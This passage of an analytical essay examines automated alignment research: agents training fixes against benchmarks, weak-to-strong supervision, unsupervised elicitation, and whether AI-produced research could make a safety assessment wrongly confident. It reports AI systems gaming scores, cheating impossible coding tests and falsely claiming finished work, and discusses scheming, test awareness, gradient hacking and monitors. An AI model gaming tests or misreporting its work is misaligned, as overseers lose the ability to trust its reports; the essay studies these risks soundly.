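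The judges considered 194 of the 415 experiments sound, valuable and new, and 73 of those also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The models were less good at choosing between their own proposals. A model's top choice was the most valuable of its five more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than the experiment the model had written down first.

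It makes sense for a researcher like that, who has plenty of good ideas but can't tell which ones they are, to test every idea. Kanke could do this because each experiment took at most 45 minutes on one GPU. But the judges were language models, which may have their own trouble telling which ideas are good.

*IdeaTaste* (2026), a benchmark that compares agents' proposals with the research that people went on to publish, is less encouraging about brute force. It found that agents know the literature and the general directions that researchers are pursuing, but seldom arrive at the same concrete approaches. The proposals that departed from human research tended to be weaker, rather than good ideas that the benchmark penalised because nobody had had them yet. If so, generating more ideas would mostly produce variations on familiar themes, and only occasionally something that a good researcher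 had missed.

Some evidence also favours the models. *6/4*, by mtslive, describes a test that Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic took records of research sessions in which a person had made a mistake, cut them off just before the mistake, and asked Claude models what to do next. Claude Mythos chose a better step than the person 64% of the time. This was an easy standard to beat because the person had gone wrong in every case. Choosing the next step is also a much smaller decision than choosing a problem, and mtslive considers models still clearly worse than people at choosing problems.

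### A trial on a production model

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This version had received some initial training that included alignment-relevant examples, but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 was the slightly less capable model on a general index of AI capabilities (156 against 158).

To keep the trial fast, Chen and colleagues let Sonnet 5 create training data but not change the training method. Petri scored each attempt on ten kinds of failure at once. The team rejected any version that got significantly worse on any of them, refused more harmless requests, or seemed more aware of being tested.

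In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had been through all of Anthropic's alignment training, closed 72%.

Anthropic describes this as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison overstates the agent's advantage, because the production procedure has to deal with far more than ten failures, including political bias, which was not one of the ten. Chen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly apply to overall alignment. Sonnet 5 was also trying to improve the Petri score itself, and the 65% is the best of more than 50 attempts, so it is probably a little too high.

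April's unsuccessful trial on Claude Sonnet 4 applied a method developed on small models to a large one, whereas in August the agent experimented directly on the large model, and on a different task. The August trial therefore doesn't show that discoveries made on very small models carry over to production models. It suggests that a lab may not need them to, if it has the resources to let agents experiment on the model it wants to align.

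This result is probably the most encouraging one in either study for the pace of alignment research. If 60 hours of an agent's work can bring a new model most of the way to Anthropic's usual standard on known failures, work on those failures could keep up even if new models arrive much more often.

### What the scores left out

Anthropic's summary overstates the results when it says that the agents' fixes in the main experiments did not degrade the models' capabilities. Scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so each method passed the check. But the test had only 200 prompts and could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

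It is also hard to explain as noise that all ten instruction-following scores fell. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, the chance of all ten falling would have been one in 1,024. The ten results aren't fully independent, because they involve only five starting models, but even the chance of five falls out of five would be only one in 32. The fixes probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. In the more cautious version of their paper, Chen and colleagues say only that the methods "largely" preserve capability. General knowledge held up better, with scores flat or higher in eight of the ten cases.

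Nobody tested whether the fixes last, either. Developers may follow alignment training with weeks of reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as writing code, and this could weaken or undo a fix that took half an hour to train.

Chen and colleagues also repeated their single-benchmark experiment on a larger scale, this time with jailbreaks. Three teams, with 24 agents in total, each tried to improve a different benchmark, and together they trained 453 models. The typical agent closed 69%, 24% or 79% of the gap, depending on the benchmark. But when they tested each team's winner on the measures the team had not been optimising, the average change was close to zero.

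This is the best evidence for Anthropic's claim that evaluation will become the bottleneck. The agents on these teams had plenty of ideas and computing power, and their scores rose much as they should. But they produced almost nothing that worked elsewhere, because one benchmark was not enough to tell a real fix from a superficial one. Chen and colleagues recommend optimising for as many benchmarks as possible, because they say it is hard to predict which will lead to general improvements.

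The work of building evaluations also never ends, because existing benchmarks get too easy as models become more capable, and someone has to choose or build new ones. Rare failures are especially hard to detect. In the week-long runs, Petri tested each version of a model in 548 conversations. An audit of that size would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

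Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with failures that have no benchmark. Researchers could train a model on the failures of earlier generations to predict which failures the next generation will have. They could develop better ways to estimate the probability of very rare behaviour. They could also build a tool that turns a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. Agents could presumably help with all of this, but people would still have to check that the new tests measured the right thing.

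### Slower feedback

Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, even with good evaluations. They think feedback on capability is easier to get, whereas the harder alignment failures may take days of running a model to observe.

If each test took two days instead of half an hour, five agents would need 60 days to test 150 methods. With 150 agents, the lab could test them all in two days, but no agent could learn from the others' results before choosing its own method. The agents seem to benefit from learning from each other. When Chen and colleagues stopped them from seeing each other's results on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23% to 17%, although with only one run of each kind, this could have been chance. More agents can make up for slow experiments only to the extent that the work can be done in parallel.

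Capability research has slow experiments too, and training a large model can take months. But alignment research has to keep up with capability research, which agents are also speeding up. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems and that this is making its work faster.

Slow experiments also weaken the argument that the number of experiments can make up for a lack of research taste. A lab that can't test everything has to choose what to test, so taste would matter most for the failures that are hardest to study. Kanke's results suggest that current models aren't very good at choosing.

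Chen and colleagues propose training models to forecast whether a method will work, so that a lab can save its slow experiments for the most promising ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes an early attempt, which trains small language models to predict which of two ideas will score higher on a benchmark before anyone tests either. Kanke found that much larger models, working as agents with no special training for the task, made better forecasts than assuming the average success rate would give. But the agents did not do measurably better than a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the proposed experiments, so their extra reading and searching didn't seem to help.

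A forecaster for alignment would also need results from past experiments to learn from, and the slowest experiments would provide the fewest.

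## Does the result help humans oversee AI smarter than they are?

A lab that could test every idea at once would still need a way to supervise a model whose work its staff can't judge. The April experiment produced better methods for learning from an unreliable teacher. But Anthropic's larger hope for these methods depends on four steps, and the experiment tested only two.

### From scoreable tasks to fuzzy ones

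The argument runs as follows:

1. Agents find much better weak-to-strong methods, using tasks that a program can score.
2. The methods also work on other kinds of task and on other models.
3. Developers use the methods to train agents to judge fuzzier work, such as how well somebody has scoped a research project.
4. Those agents take on alignment research that no program can score.

This is a bootstrapping argument, in which each step makes the next one possible. Wen and colleagues write that solving weak-to-strong supervision "in a general way" would allow the later steps.

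The April evidence for step 1 is good. Even if luck inflated the 0.97, the agents' best methods clearly beat the earlier ones on the chat data. The evidence that the agents' methods work elsewhere is mixed, and none yet works "in a general way". The best method carried over to maths and partly to code, another failed on code, and the trial on Claude Sonnet 4 found no clear benefit.

Neither of Anthropic's studies tested the methods on fuzzy work, such as Anthropic's own example of scoping research projects. To try this, researchers could choose the better plan from each of many pairs, though they would often choose wrongly. They could then train Claude on their choices with a method such as EM Posterior, which overrides a label when the model's prediction strongly favours the other answer and the labeller seems unreliable. If that worked, Claude would judge plans better than the researchers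 who trained it.

Claude would need clear and mostly correct preferences about research plans before this training began, and there is some reason to doubt that it has them. Sonnet 4's preferences were too weak to correct labels even on chat replies, and models in Kanke's experiment were poor at picking the best of their own proposals. Better models, or better ways of questioning them, may solve this problem.

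Researchers would also find it hard to know whether the training had worked. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, they can't directly measure how well a skill has generalised to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. They would need either a theory good enough to predict the result or a better way to judge the task, perhaps by breaking it into smaller questions or having two AIs debate it.

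In April, the researchers could tell that one method had made the student worse than its teacher on code because they had the correct labels. With research plans, they would see only that the model confidently disagreed with them, which it would also do if the method had worked.

Researchers could test step 3 more directly by using people as the weak teachers. Burns and colleagues suggested having schoolchildren of about eight or nine supervise the strongest models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't, or research projects that finished too recently for the model to have read about them. For example, novices could choose between project plans, Claude could train on their choices, and experts could check the result. (The August trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained a slightly stronger model isn't a substitute, because an auditing tool could score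 its work.)

A good result would show that the method can turn novice judgements into expert ones. Claiming that it also works beyond expert level would still be an extrapolation, but a much better supported one than it is now.

### Is a small model a good stand-in for a person?

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses in 2023 that also apply to the April experiment. Future models will probably be better at copying their supervisors' mistakes, and the student may have read good human answers during its initial training. A student trained on large amounts of human text has probably seen people praise and criticise advice many times, so the teacher may have had to do little more than indicate that helpfulness was the criterion.

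Burns and colleagues had AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, label pictures for a newer model that had learned only from unlabelled images. The newer model became much more accurate than AlexNet, which suggests that a student can outdo its teacher without having seen the correct answers beforehand. But the pictures showed things people can recognise, so the experiment is weak evidence about knowledge that no person has.

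Later research supports the idea that much of the student's ability to outdo a weak teacher comes from its earlier training. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) combines a theoretical analysis with tests on hundreds of checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different stages of training. The ability was absent at first and appeared fairly abruptly during the initial training. In the theoretical analysis, a student without that training can't pick out anything useful from the noise in the labels.

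A weak supervisor probably can't draw out an understanding of very advanced alignment research from a model that hasn't already learned it some other way. Reinforcement learning on hard problems might teach it, but Burns and colleagues suspected that knowledge acquired in such ways would be harder to draw out than knowledge learned from human text.

People supervising very advanced AI will also have to judge unfamiliar material. The April teacher had an easier task because it labelled examples from the same collections it had learned from. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), the teacher learned from ordinary photographs and then labelled photographs with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of the 19.

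Their partial remedy, RAVEN, uses several teachers. The student starts with examples on which all the teachers agree, then learns how much weight to give each teacher while it learns the task. It usually gave the most weight to the best teacher without being told which one that was. On preference tasks, including one where teachers trained to judge helpfulness had to judge harmlessness, RAVEN did 33% better than the best alternative.

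A lab could try this with human supervisors from different backgrounds, but it wouldn't help much with mistakes they all make, because they would agree on those examples.

### Mistakes that teacher and student share

A student can correct its teacher only where it knows something the teacher doesn't. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much this matters. Their measure builds on an older one, which takes how often two models are right or wrong on the same questions and removes the overlap that their accuracy alone would produce:

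$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{observed overlap} - \text{overlap expected by chance}}{1 - \text{overlap expected by chance}}$$

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of two-choice questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, that is 16 points above 68%, out of a possible 32, so their similarity is 0.5. Goel and colleagues extended this measure to account for the probability a model gives each answer.

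Goel and colleagues found that, across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more from weak teachers on tasks where student and teacher were less similar. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. This is a problem for any plan in which each generation of models supervises the next. People may be more useful teachers in this respect because they differ from models in many ways, but a model trained on human writing could still share many human misconceptions.

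It is easy to see how a shared mistake would mislead EM Posterior, which treats the student's leaning as partly independent evidence about the right answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reply B is better but both models favour A because it flatters the user. The student gives A a 70% chance of being better. The teacher also chooses A, and the method estimates that the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples. Bayes' rule then gives

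$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.6}{0.7 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4} \approx 0.78$$

The method has become more confident in the wrong answer because it counted one weakness twice.

A teacher's error rate therefore matters less than which of its errors the student learns. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified mathematical model of a student. In this model, the best teacher for one student may not be the best for another, and weighting several teachers by their errors alone can give results arbitrarily far from the best possible.

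Suppose two teachers each label 70% of chat comparisons correctly. One makes random mistakes, which tend to cancel out during training. The other mislabels comparisons whenever the worse reply is longer. A student can easily learn to prefer longer replies, so the second teacher is likely to produce a worse student.

This is a serious problem for fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, where people make systematic errors of judgement. The small Qwen teacher surely had systematic biases too, but a method that corrects those may not correct the biases of a researcher judging an argument slightly too hard for them to follow.

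Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the teacher's error is one of the main limits on the student, and that a student trained too hard on weak labels can come to rely on them too much. Stopping training early could help, but Burns and colleagues used correct labels to decide when to stop, and people supervising superhuman work wouldn't have any.

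### A stress test of methods that use the model's own beliefs

If the teacher is unreliable, a developer might rely more on information already in the student model. Several of the April methods do this, including EM Posterior and CCS + Evolution Strategy.

Both borrow from unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out a model's knowledge without any correct labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues used an algorithm to search for a set of true-or-false labels that were logically consistent and that the model could predict from one another. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on human labels for spotting common misconceptions, checking maths and judging helpfulness.

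In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests may make such methods look better than they are. The group, which included Anthropic researchers and fellows, built datasets with three difficulties that the usual ones often lack. They then tried a range of existing methods on Meta's Llama models. One was contrast-consistent search (CCS), the starting point of the April method with the same initials.

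One difficulty is that something other than truth may stand out more to the model. Canavan and colleagues took pairs of solutions to school maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a remark that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than ten percentage points. Adding extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than five points, and changing the tense by less than two.

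They also used LIAR, a collection of political statements labeled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. The only exceptions combined many patterns from the model's internal activity.

The examples people most want to catch may also be rare. Canavan and colleagues tested whether the methods could rank safe sequences of computer commands above malicious ones after seeing training examples of which 99% or 100% were safe. A method's score was the chance that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing scores 0.5. The only method to score above 0.75 had learned from an easy task with correct labels (deciding which of two numbers was larger). It scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with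 an 8-billion-parameter one.

Finally, some questions have no answer that the model could know. Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political value judgements, hoping the methods would be confident about the maths and unsure about the politics. None did this well. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a shorter account on Anthropic's blog, reports that one method classified every politically liberal answer as correct.

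The two "hopes" were to combine many unsupervised predictors and to mix unsupervised training with training on easy labelled tasks. Both sometimes helped, but not reliably.

Canavan and colleagues didn't test weak-to-strong methods. The April methods have some protection because they also use a teacher. CCS + Evolution Strategy trains mostly on examples where the pattern it has found in the student's internal activity agrees with the teacher's labels. If that pattern reflected political leaning while the teacher judged accuracy, the two would often disagree, and the method would give those examples little weight. This protection disappears if the misleading feature also sways the teacher, as flattery often sways people.

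April's chat task also avoided the other two difficulties. People had preferred one of the replies in each comparison, and neither "A" nor "B" had to be rare as the correct answer. With research plans, really good ones may be rare, and for some pairs nobody may be able to tell which is better. The stress test doesn't show that the April methods would fail in these conditions, but a PGR of 0.97 on chat replies is little evidence that they would succeed.

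### Alien science

Anthropic also worries that automated researchers may find methods that score well but that people can't understand or verify, which it calls "alien science". People could understand and verify the April methods. Wen and colleagues found them much quicker to check than to invent, and even the one they called alien had a published precedent.

Epiplexity, which scored 0.62, is easier to understand than its name suggests. The method trains the student once and records how much its error on each example falls between the first and last time it trains on that example. A large fall suggests the label fits a pattern the student can learn, while almost no fall suggests the label is noise. The method then trains the student again with the labels of the least learnable 40% of examples moved towards fifty-fifty.

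Anyone who understands this can also guess, without a test score, where the method will fail. If the teacher always rates longer replies higher, the student can learn that bias, so the method will tend to treat labels that reflect it as reliable.

That kind of understanding matters most in steps 3 and 4 of the bootstrapping argument. If a task has known answers, researchers can check whether a method works on new data even if they don't understand why it works. Without known answers, they have to rely on knowing why the method worked before and whether the same conditions hold. Burns and colleagues made a similar point in 2023, writing that high benchmark scores alone would not justify enough trust in methods for aligning superhuman models.

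Wen and colleagues expect that agents rewarded only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify. Science would then be "no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing". They suggest legibility training, which presumably means rewarding agents for work that people can follow, but they don't describe how to do it.

Rewarding explanations that people find clear could also reward wrong ones. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier research in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate.

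In August, Chen and colleagues required agents to produce legible work instead of training them to do so. The monitor that compared each agent's short paper with its code also rejected papers that left out details needed to reproduce the work. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the methods as increasingly complex over time for all ten kinds of misbehaviour. But most methods still came from well-known families in the published literature, which should make them easier to follow.

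Arcadia Impact's agents had no such requirement, and their descriptions of their work became harder to follow as each run went on. One title from late in the run on backdoors described an experiment that "completes the keying x meta 2x2". The work itself seemed reasonable, so the problem was unclear language rather than alien science, but people still can't check an experiment if they can't tell what it was. The August agents may have avoided some of this by starting each attempt in a fresh session.

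One reader of Arcadia's account suggested having an agent submit written instructions instead of a finished solution. A second agent would follow the instructions, and the score would depend on how well the resulting solution worked. This would reward complete and usable explanations without asking people to rate them. But if both agents were copies of Claude, the second might understand shorthand that a person couldn't, so people would still need to try following some of the instructions.

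## Could honest AI researchers wrongly conclude that a model is safe?

In the last step of Anthropic's bootstrapping argument, agents take on alignment research that no program can score. Somebody then has to use that research to decide whether the next model is safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues argue that whoever decides could be confident and catastrophically wrong, even if none of the agents meant to mislead anyone.

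They assume that the agents aren't scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. An agent can game a score, as some did in April, without scheming. They are concerned about research that looks convincing but contains mistakes nobody notices. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, a forum post from February 2025, had already discussed John Wentworth's argument that disaster would typically come from AI "slop" rather than scheming.

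### Each model helps assess the next

Bowkis and colleagues call the final judgement an overall safety assessment. It is an estimate, based on all the available evidence, of the probability that the next model isn't scheming. It could be a formal safety case, a risk report, a collection of test results or one person's opinion. It also has to be calibrated, so if a developer gives each of many models a 1% chance of scheming, about one in a hundred of them should be scheming.

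The plan they examine starts with a model, Agent 0, that really isn't scheming. Copies of Agent 0 work with human researchers to align the more capable Agent 1, and together they assess it. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps align and assess Agent 2. People hand over more of the research each time. The hope is that if each model is only a little more capable than the last, its predecessor will be able to align it.

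This plan could fail because Agent 0 was scheming after all and sabotaged the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a way to align the next model, though at least everyone would know that. Bowkis and colleagues instead consider a third case, in which the researchers fail but believe they have succeeded. Such a mistake could affect later generations too, because if Agent 3 is scheming and passes its assessment, it will help to assess Agent 4.

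People are unreliable at judging how much a test result implies about a model with real opportunities to do harm, and how much confidence all the results together justify. A safety assessment depends on both judgements.

Honest scientists often reach wrong conclusions, and later work usually corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light waves. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Being wrong about the aether for decades did little harm, but if researchers wrongly conclude that a model is safe overall, the first clear evidence of their mistake might be a catastrophe.

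### Why the mistakes would be harder to find

Human researchers would make mistakes in these assessments too. Bowkis and colleagues think agents' mistakes would be harder to find, largely because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent's early reports each contain 20 mistakes and reviewers notice 16 of them. Training on the reviewers' approval teaches the agent to avoid those 16 but not the other four. The reports are now much better, but the share of mistakes that reviewers catch has fallen from 80% to zero, and they can't tell from a clean review that four remain.

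Agents may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that writes a test for scheming and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might spot that name, but language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from very subtle clues, so a model could also recognise a test from details that no reviewer would check. The April agents' hacks also surprised the researchers.

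The amount of research makes checking it even harder. Chen and colleagues' August runs produced 1,601 methods, each with its own short paper. At half an hour per paper, one person would need 20 working weeks to read them all. Reviewers in a hurry will miss more mistakes, and an assessment that draws on thousands of papers has more places where one could go unnoticed.

Agents may come to rely on arguments that people can't follow at all, perhaps because the arguments use unfamiliar concepts or patterns learned from huge amounts of data. This is probably a later problem. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argues that alignment researchers will be able to understand a human-level automated researcher's work because it is in their own field.

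Bowkis and colleagues support the general worry with evidence that two models from April 2026 sometimes faked success when they couldn't achieve it. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But researchers could measure these rates only because they knew the tasks were impossible. Nobody has a comparable figure for mistakes that went unnoticed. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch.

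Their last reason is that agents are likely to make correlated mistakes. Copies of one model share weights, training and data, so they may all get the same thing wrong. This can make an assessment wrong even if every paper in it accurately reports its own results and their uncertainty.

### Ten papers and one assumption

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that researchers start out thinking there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming. Agents then write ten papers about the model, all reassuring. Each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is.

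The odds of scheming start at 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. If the papers are independent, each one halves the odds:

$$0.25 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} \approx 0.00024$$

The chance of scheming is now about 0.02%, or one in 4,000, and most people would call that good news.

But suppose all ten papers rely so heavily on the same assumption that together they provide only as much evidence as one. The odds then halve only once, to 0.125, which is a chance of about 11%. The risk is more than 400 times as high as it seemed, even though nobody has misreported anything.

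Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar case, without numbers, in which ten papers assume that the "persona selection model" is the right way to understand how agents behave. This is roughly the theory that training makes a model take on one of the many human-like characters it learned from text. If the theory is wrong, all ten papers could be wrong for the same reason.

Most real cases would fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. Say there is a 90% chance that the shared assumption is true, in which case the papers are independent. If it is false, a scheming model would produce the same ten results as a safe one, so the papers are worthless. The odds of scheming are then

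$$0.25 \times \left(0.9 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} + 0.1\right) \approx 0.025$$

or a chance of about 2.5%. Almost all of this comes from the 10% doubt about the assumption. Another thousand papers of the same kind would only bring the chance down to 2.4%, whereas halving the doubt about the assumption would roughly halve the risk. A lab in this position should stop producing reassuring papers and test the assumption.

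That advice is useful only if someone knows what the papers have in common. It's easy to see that two papers use the same interpretability technique, but other connections are much harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues point out that a group of papers can be connected even if no two of them are. For example, if you toss two fair coins, there are three facts to learn: how the first landed, how the second landed, and whether they match. Knowing one of these doesn't help you guess either of the others, but you can work out the third from any two. A check that compared papers in pairs would miss a connection like this.

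The connections can also change suddenly. Many papers might assume that a model can't do gradient hacking (deliberately influencing how training changes it). If the next model learns to do it, the arguments in all those papers fail at once. One reader of the paper compared this with the pricing of mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts estimated how often loans would go bad together using data from years when house prices had only risen, and their estimates failed when prices fell.

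Anthropic's August study already has some overlaps of this kind. Claude models served as the agents, the monitors that checked the agents' code, and the auditor and judge in the Petri tests. If Claude tends to overlook some kind of misbehaviour, all of them might overlook it. Simple rules, rather than a language model, scored some of the benchmarks, which gives the study some protection.

The question sets in the deception score also overlapped, since all three came from the same benchmark, MASK. This may help explain why the winning method closed 82% of the gap on those questions but did much worse when Petri's auditor pressured the model. Chen and colleagues did use a different benchmark for the held-out test.

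### Will people just trust AI research less?

Another reader of the paper doubted that people would be so easily misled. If people know that AI research contains convincing mistakes, they will trust it less, as many programmers already do with AI-written code. On this view, the main harm is lost productivity. A lab might learn only as much from millions of AI-written papers as from thousands of human ones.

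Some of this will surely happen, and it would help, but giving each paper less weight doesn't solve the problem of shared mistakes. Suppose a cautious reader of the example above treats each result as only 1.2 times as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming, instead of twice as likely. Ten papers then leave the chance of scheming at about 4%, which seems suitably cautious. But 38 papers bring it back down to 0.02%, and agents could write the extra 28 very quickly. To be safe, the reader has to limit the total weight of the papers, which again means judging how much they have in common.

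The reader also expected people to stay closer to their initial beliefs. If so, a large research programme might do little to settle disagreements about whether to deploy a model. Two people with initial estimates of 50% and 2% could read the same thousand papers and still disagree about deployment.

### Can more copies check the work?

Leike suggested in January 2026 that labs could make up for agents' poor judgement by having them try many things, filter the findings, and replicate the most interesting results many times. Jacob Pfau, who later co-wrote the paper with Bowkis, disagreed. Pfau argued that individual scientists don't have especially good judgement either, and that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research, much of that protection would disappear.

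Replication by copies of the same model would still catch lucky results and coding errors. It would be much less likely to catch a mistaken assumption in the experiment's design, because the copies would tend to make the same assumption. Models from different companies might do better, but Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which suggests that this advantage could shrink as models improve.

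Pfau also argued that people can't check an agent's judgement separately from the rest of its work, because even routine coding involves dozens of small choices and nobody has time to check them all.

Leike agreed that correlated mistakes were worth worrying about, but he expected a period when agents do more and more of the research while people still evaluate the important results. When people notice that the agents keep making the same mistake, they can change the agents' instructions. He also thought that most of the small choices don't matter much.

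This seems right for mistakes that people eventually notice, and a lab could learn a lot during such a period about what its agents tend to get wrong. It doesn't help with mistakes that people keep missing, which are the ones Bowkis and colleagues have in mind. Someone still has to know which of an agent's choices matter, even if only a few do.

### Two remedies and their gaps

If a lab can't rely on catching these mistakes afterwards, it needs agents that make sound judgements in the first place. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to get such agents.

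A developer could train agents on easier tasks that people can judge, and trust the skill to carry over to harder ones. In an optimistic version of this idea, reinforcement learning on more and more checkable tasks eventually gives models good judgement in general. Models' skill at writing is weak evidence that they will learn skills people can't judge. Nobody can state exact rules for good prose, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can reliably judge it when they read it, so developers can train on those judgements directly.

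But as with weak-to-strong methods, nobody could check whether the skill had carried over. Bowkis and colleagues worry less about a skill failing when a model moves from training to real use, because developers can keep training the model on the situations it meets in use.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which would help people judge the hard tasks themselves. In a debate, for example, two AIs argue for and against a claim, and a person may only have to judge the one point that decides the disagreement. This works best if the argument is like a mathematical proof, which can be rejected for a single false step.

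Unlike a proof, an overall safety assessment may depend on smaller questions that experts also disagree about, such as how much an experiment on a model organism (a model deliberately trained to misbehave) reveals about the next agent. Breaking the problem up is still useful if these questions are easier than the original one, but nobody knows how often they are in alignment research.

Even correct answers to the smaller questions may not be enough to tell us how likely the model is to be scheming. In the invented example, ten debates could establish beyond doubt that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is scheming. The chance of scheming could still be 0.02%, 11% or anything in between, depending on what the papers share. Bowkis and colleagues say existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine correlated answers.

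Pfau's later debate experiments show a related limit. One model criticised a proposed solution, another wrote a rebuttal, and a judge scored the solution. Averaging the judge's scores across several critiques and rebuttals helped a lot. Selecting the critique that most lowered the judge's score made little difference, except in one coding setting. Averaging reduces random errors, but if the critics and the judge all share a mistake, the average will contain it.

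Bowkis and colleagues suggest some ways to make progress. Safety engineers already use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of how each piece of evidence depends on the others, and a lab could draw one for its own assessment. But the diagram can include only the connections that somebody has thought of.

A more unusual suggestion is to have an agent regularly condense a large body of research into a few new papers, so that people could read everything that matters. The developer would score the new papers by how well a second agent could predict the conclusions of the original research after reading only them. This score wouldn't penalise shared mistakes. If a hundred papers reached the same wrong conclusion, the highest-scoring summary would lead the second agent to predict that conclusion. The benefit is that people would have a better chance of spotting the mistake themselves.

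### Do benchmarks avoid the problem?

In one version of their August paper, Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument and reply that their own kind of work is "comparatively safe to automate". An agent's mistakes can go unnoticed when its research is evaluated by flawed human judgement, but the August study used benchmarks instead.

This is a good answer to much of the argument, because the evaluator tests the trained model and ignores the explanation. A method that doesn't work gets a low score however persuasive its paper is, so the agents gain nothing by appealing to reviewers. It also doesn't matter if a mistake is unfamiliar or an argument is hard to follow. Agents are probably safe enough to use now for finding methods that improve a known measure, with precautions against cheating.

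But people chose the benchmarks, and a mistake in that choice would affect every method. People also have to judge what the results mean for safety. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluations are only proxies for how a model would behave in use. A developer citing the 82% on deception in a safety assessment would have to decide how much that result shows about a much larger model doing different work. Bowkis and colleagues worry about this sort of judgement. Their argument is compatible with the August reply, because theirs is about assessing a model and the reply is about searching for training methods.

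### Would people do any better?

Another fair objection is that human alignment research has the same flaws. People choose bad proxies, share fashionable assumptions and approve of work that confirms what they already think. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and claim only that the mistakes would be harder to find in research done by AI.

They give good reasons for thinking so but no measurements. One of the reasons may also partly support the opposite conclusion. If agents make different mistakes from people, reviewers may not know what to look for, but they are also less likely to share the agents' misconceptions. A team of people and agents could then catch more mistakes than a team of only one or the other.

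One of their proposed experiments could help settle this. A "red team" would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a "blue team" would try to find them with the help of other agents. If researchers also planted typical human errors, they could compare how many of each kind the blue team caught. Deliberately hidden errors may differ from honest ones, so real mistakes from past agent runs would be worth including too.

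Carlsmith is more optimistic about automating alignment research, but he says researchers usually have good reason to believe that a human colleague was trying to get the right answer. They may not have that reason with an AI, so they have to rely more on checking the work itself.

A lab has to compare an AI-assisted safety assessment with the one it would otherwise have. If the alternative is a hurried assessment by a few overworked people, agents could easily improve it. But they might also make everyone more confident than the improvement justifies, leading the lab to deploy a model it would otherwise have held back.

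### Is alignment research like other sciences?

Carlsmith is optimistic because much alignment research resembles ordinary experimental science. Companies have strong financial reasons to automate sciences such as biology, so Carlsmith expects them to work hard on checking research done by AI in general.

This is persuasive for individual experiments. But Carlsmith adds that a safety case is at least partly conceptual work, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues argue something similar, though they and Carlsmith differ more on how hard this work will be. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that the first AI able to match top human alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that nobody can test by experiment.

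One reader of Carlsmith's essay thought that even ordinary science depends more on conceptual work than this suggests. The reader had found two figures for how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters after releasing them, roughly one millisecond and ten. Repeating both experiments would have produced the same two numbers. The reader's explanation was that one experiment rested on a wrong assumption and hadn't measured reabsorption at all.

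Carlsmith answered that scientists can usually test an explanation like this once someone has suggested it. The reader agreed that people can often confirm a problem after an AI points it out, but said they can't confirm an AI's report that nothing is missing. That limitation matters a great deal for an overall safety assessment, because the people relying on it need to know whether the agents have overlooked anything serious.

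## What would justify handing over more of the work?

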